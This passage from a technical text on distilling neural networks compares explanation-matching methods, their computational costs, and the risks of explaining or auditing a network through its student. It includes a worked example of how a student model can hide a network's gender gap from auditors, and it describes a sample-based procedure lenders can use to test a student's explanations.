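If ordinary distillation leaves the student's reasons undetermined, a natural remedy is to include the teacher's explanations in training, as DiXtill does for financial tweets. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues add a similar term to the loss for image classifiers:

$$L = L_{\text{distillation}} + \lambda\,\big[1 - \cos(E_T, E_S)\big]$$

$E_T$ and $E_S$ are the teacher's and student's heatmaps for the class the teacher predicts. On the bird photographs with swapped backgrounds, the extra term raised agreement from 61.8% to 69.1%. With five times as much training and blended pairs of pictures as extra examples, agreement was 69.2% without the term and 80.2% with it. These gains in agreement are stronger evidence than a better match between heatmaps, because the training rewards that match directly.

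For ordinary photographs, the gain was larger with less training data. With 50 images per class, agreement between a ResNet-34 teacher and a ResNet-18 student rose from 55.5% to 61.7%, and accuracy from 49.8% to 54.9%. With the full ImageNet training set, agreement rose only from 81.2% to 81.6%, and accuracy didn't change.

They also distilled a teacher trained to keep its heatmaps inside boxes around the objects. On one measure of localisation, the teacher scored 75.7, the ordinary student 60.1 and the explanation-matched student 71.1. On another, the teacher scored only 21.3, and matching explanations lowered the student's score from 31.6 to 24.8. Simply getting better at finding objects would be unlikely to lower the second score, so the explanation-matched student seems to have learned its teacher's behaviour.

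In XDistillation, the method of Alharbi and colleagues, a separate small network learns to predict the teacher's SHAP explanation from the picture, and the student uses this prediction along with its own features. The overlap between the student's and the teacher's explanations rose from 68.3% to 70.5% for SHAP, from 56.1% to 62.0% for Grad-CAM and from 50.1% to 54.4% for LIME. The average squared distance between the explanations barely changed, for example from 0.027 to 0.026 for SHAP. Accuracy rose from 90.2% to 90.9%, but the student also had 27% more parameters, which could account for the gain.

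As with DiXtill, matching explanations can require the computation that distillation was supposed to avoid. At 1,000 runs per explanation, the lender would need more than two days to explain all 100,000 past applications with KernelSHAP. Grad-CAM needs much less computation but, like other gradient methods, requires access to the network's internals.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also tried computing each explanation only once. Image training uses many cropped and flipped copies of each picture, and the teacher normally has to process every copy. They instead stored the teacher's output and heatmap for the original picture, and cropped and flipped the heatmap along with the picture. These are the accuracies of the students on ImageNet, with agreement in brackets:

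| Training | 50 images per class | 200 images per class | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation, teacher sees every copy | 37.3% (40.2%) | 51.3% (55.6%) | 71.2% (78.8%) |
| Explanations matched, teacher sees every copy | 45.4% (49.0%) | 55.7% (60.7%) | 71.9% (79.8%) |
| Stored outputs only | 33.4% (35.7%) | 50.4% (54.5%) | 68.7% (75.2%) |
| Stored outputs and explanations | 38.7% (41.7%) | 53.6% (58.3%) | 69.5% (76.4%) |

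Distillation with stored explanations worked better than ordinary distillation when data were scarce, but worse with the full training set. It always worked better than distillation with stored outputs alone, so stored explanations are useful mainly when running the teacher repeatedly takes too much computation.

### What a poor copy is still good for

Low agreement with the original doesn't matter if the student makes the decisions itself. Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest that people who distrust explanations of black boxes, as Rudin does, might use the student instead of the black box. But the student can be much less accurate. Their student of a network called DR-CAML had an F1 score of 0.326, compared with 0.536 for the network and 0.271 for a linear model trained on the true codes.

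A student can also give a rough picture of what a network has learned if the reader groups closely correlated features. In the table of missed payments and overdrafts, the two scores add up to 0.30 for the network and for both students. Payment trouble therefore accounts for the refusal in all three models, which differ only in how the score is divided between missed payments and overdrafts. A developer can use a student to learn whether the network relies mostly on payment trouble or on income, even if that student would mislead an individual applicant.

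Someone contesting a decision needs the network's actual reasons. Wood-Doughty and colleagues advise users to check whether the student and teacher agree on the specific prediction before relying on the student's explanation. This check catches some bad explanations, but the applicant in the table would pass it because all three models give her 0.60.

Auditing a network through its student is riskier still, because the student may be fairer or less fair than the network. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that distillation can alter a model's social biases in ways that standard performance measures don't reveal. This can happen by accident, but Aïvodji and colleagues showed in 2019 that an owner can also deliberately choose a high-fidelity student that hides a black box's unfairness.

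The arithmetic is simple. Suppose the lender's network approves 350 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. The lender looks for a student that refuses 50 of the approved men and approves 50 of the refused women:

| | Men approved | Women approved | Agreement with network, men | Agreement with network, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 70% | 50% | | |
| Student | 60% | 60% | 90% | 90% |

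The student has 90% fidelity and shows no gap. When the two groups are the same size, a student can hide a gap of *g* by disagreeing with the network on only *g*/2 of the applicants. Separate fidelity figures for men and women don't reveal this, because both are 90%. An auditor has to look at the direction of the student's disagreements, which all go against the men and in favour of the women. An auditor who can see the network's own decisions can compare its approval rates directly, without the student.

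Explaining the original network directly doesn't protect an auditor against every dishonest owner. Wood-Doughty and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Slack and colleagues showing that LIME and SHAP can produce innocuous explanations for models built to behave in racist or sexist ways.

### Testing a sample of cases

Before a lender gives applicants a student's explanations, it can measure on a sample how well those explanations agree with explanations of the original model. The sample should contain the kind of cases the lender will have to explain, such as 100 recent refusals that the student didn't train on. A random sample may contain almost no applicants whose features don't follow the usual correlations, so the lender should add some and report their results separately.

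The lender then explains each refusal on both models, using the same method and the same reference case, and counts how often the main reason is the same. Explaining the network a second time with new random numbers shows how much of the mismatch is sampling noise. It also needs a control like the one Stanton and colleagues used, such as a student of a different network. Suppose the results are:

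| Comparison | Same main reason, out of 100 refusals |
|---|---|
| Network, explained twice | 95 |
| Network and its student | 72 |
| Network and the student of another network | 70 |

Noise accounts for only about five mismatches, so the student's main reason often differs from the network's. The student also matches the network hardly more often than a student that never learned from it, so most of the 72 matches probably come from patterns that any decent model of loan defaults would learn. The lender shouldn't present this student's reasons as the network's.

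The lender should also compare the two models' outputs on the perturbed copies, much as the screening test for proxy language models does. Large gaps show which features the student handles differently from the original, and the lender can add the copies with those gaps to the student's training data. It then has to repeat the test on new applicants.

Explaining the network twice for each of 100 refusals takes 200,000 runs, or less than seven minutes. If the main reasons match in all *n* cases, the true rate of mismatches is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, or 3% for 100 cases and 1% for 300. An applicant who contests her refusal could still be one of the exceptions, but the lender can explain the network's own decision in her case in two seconds.
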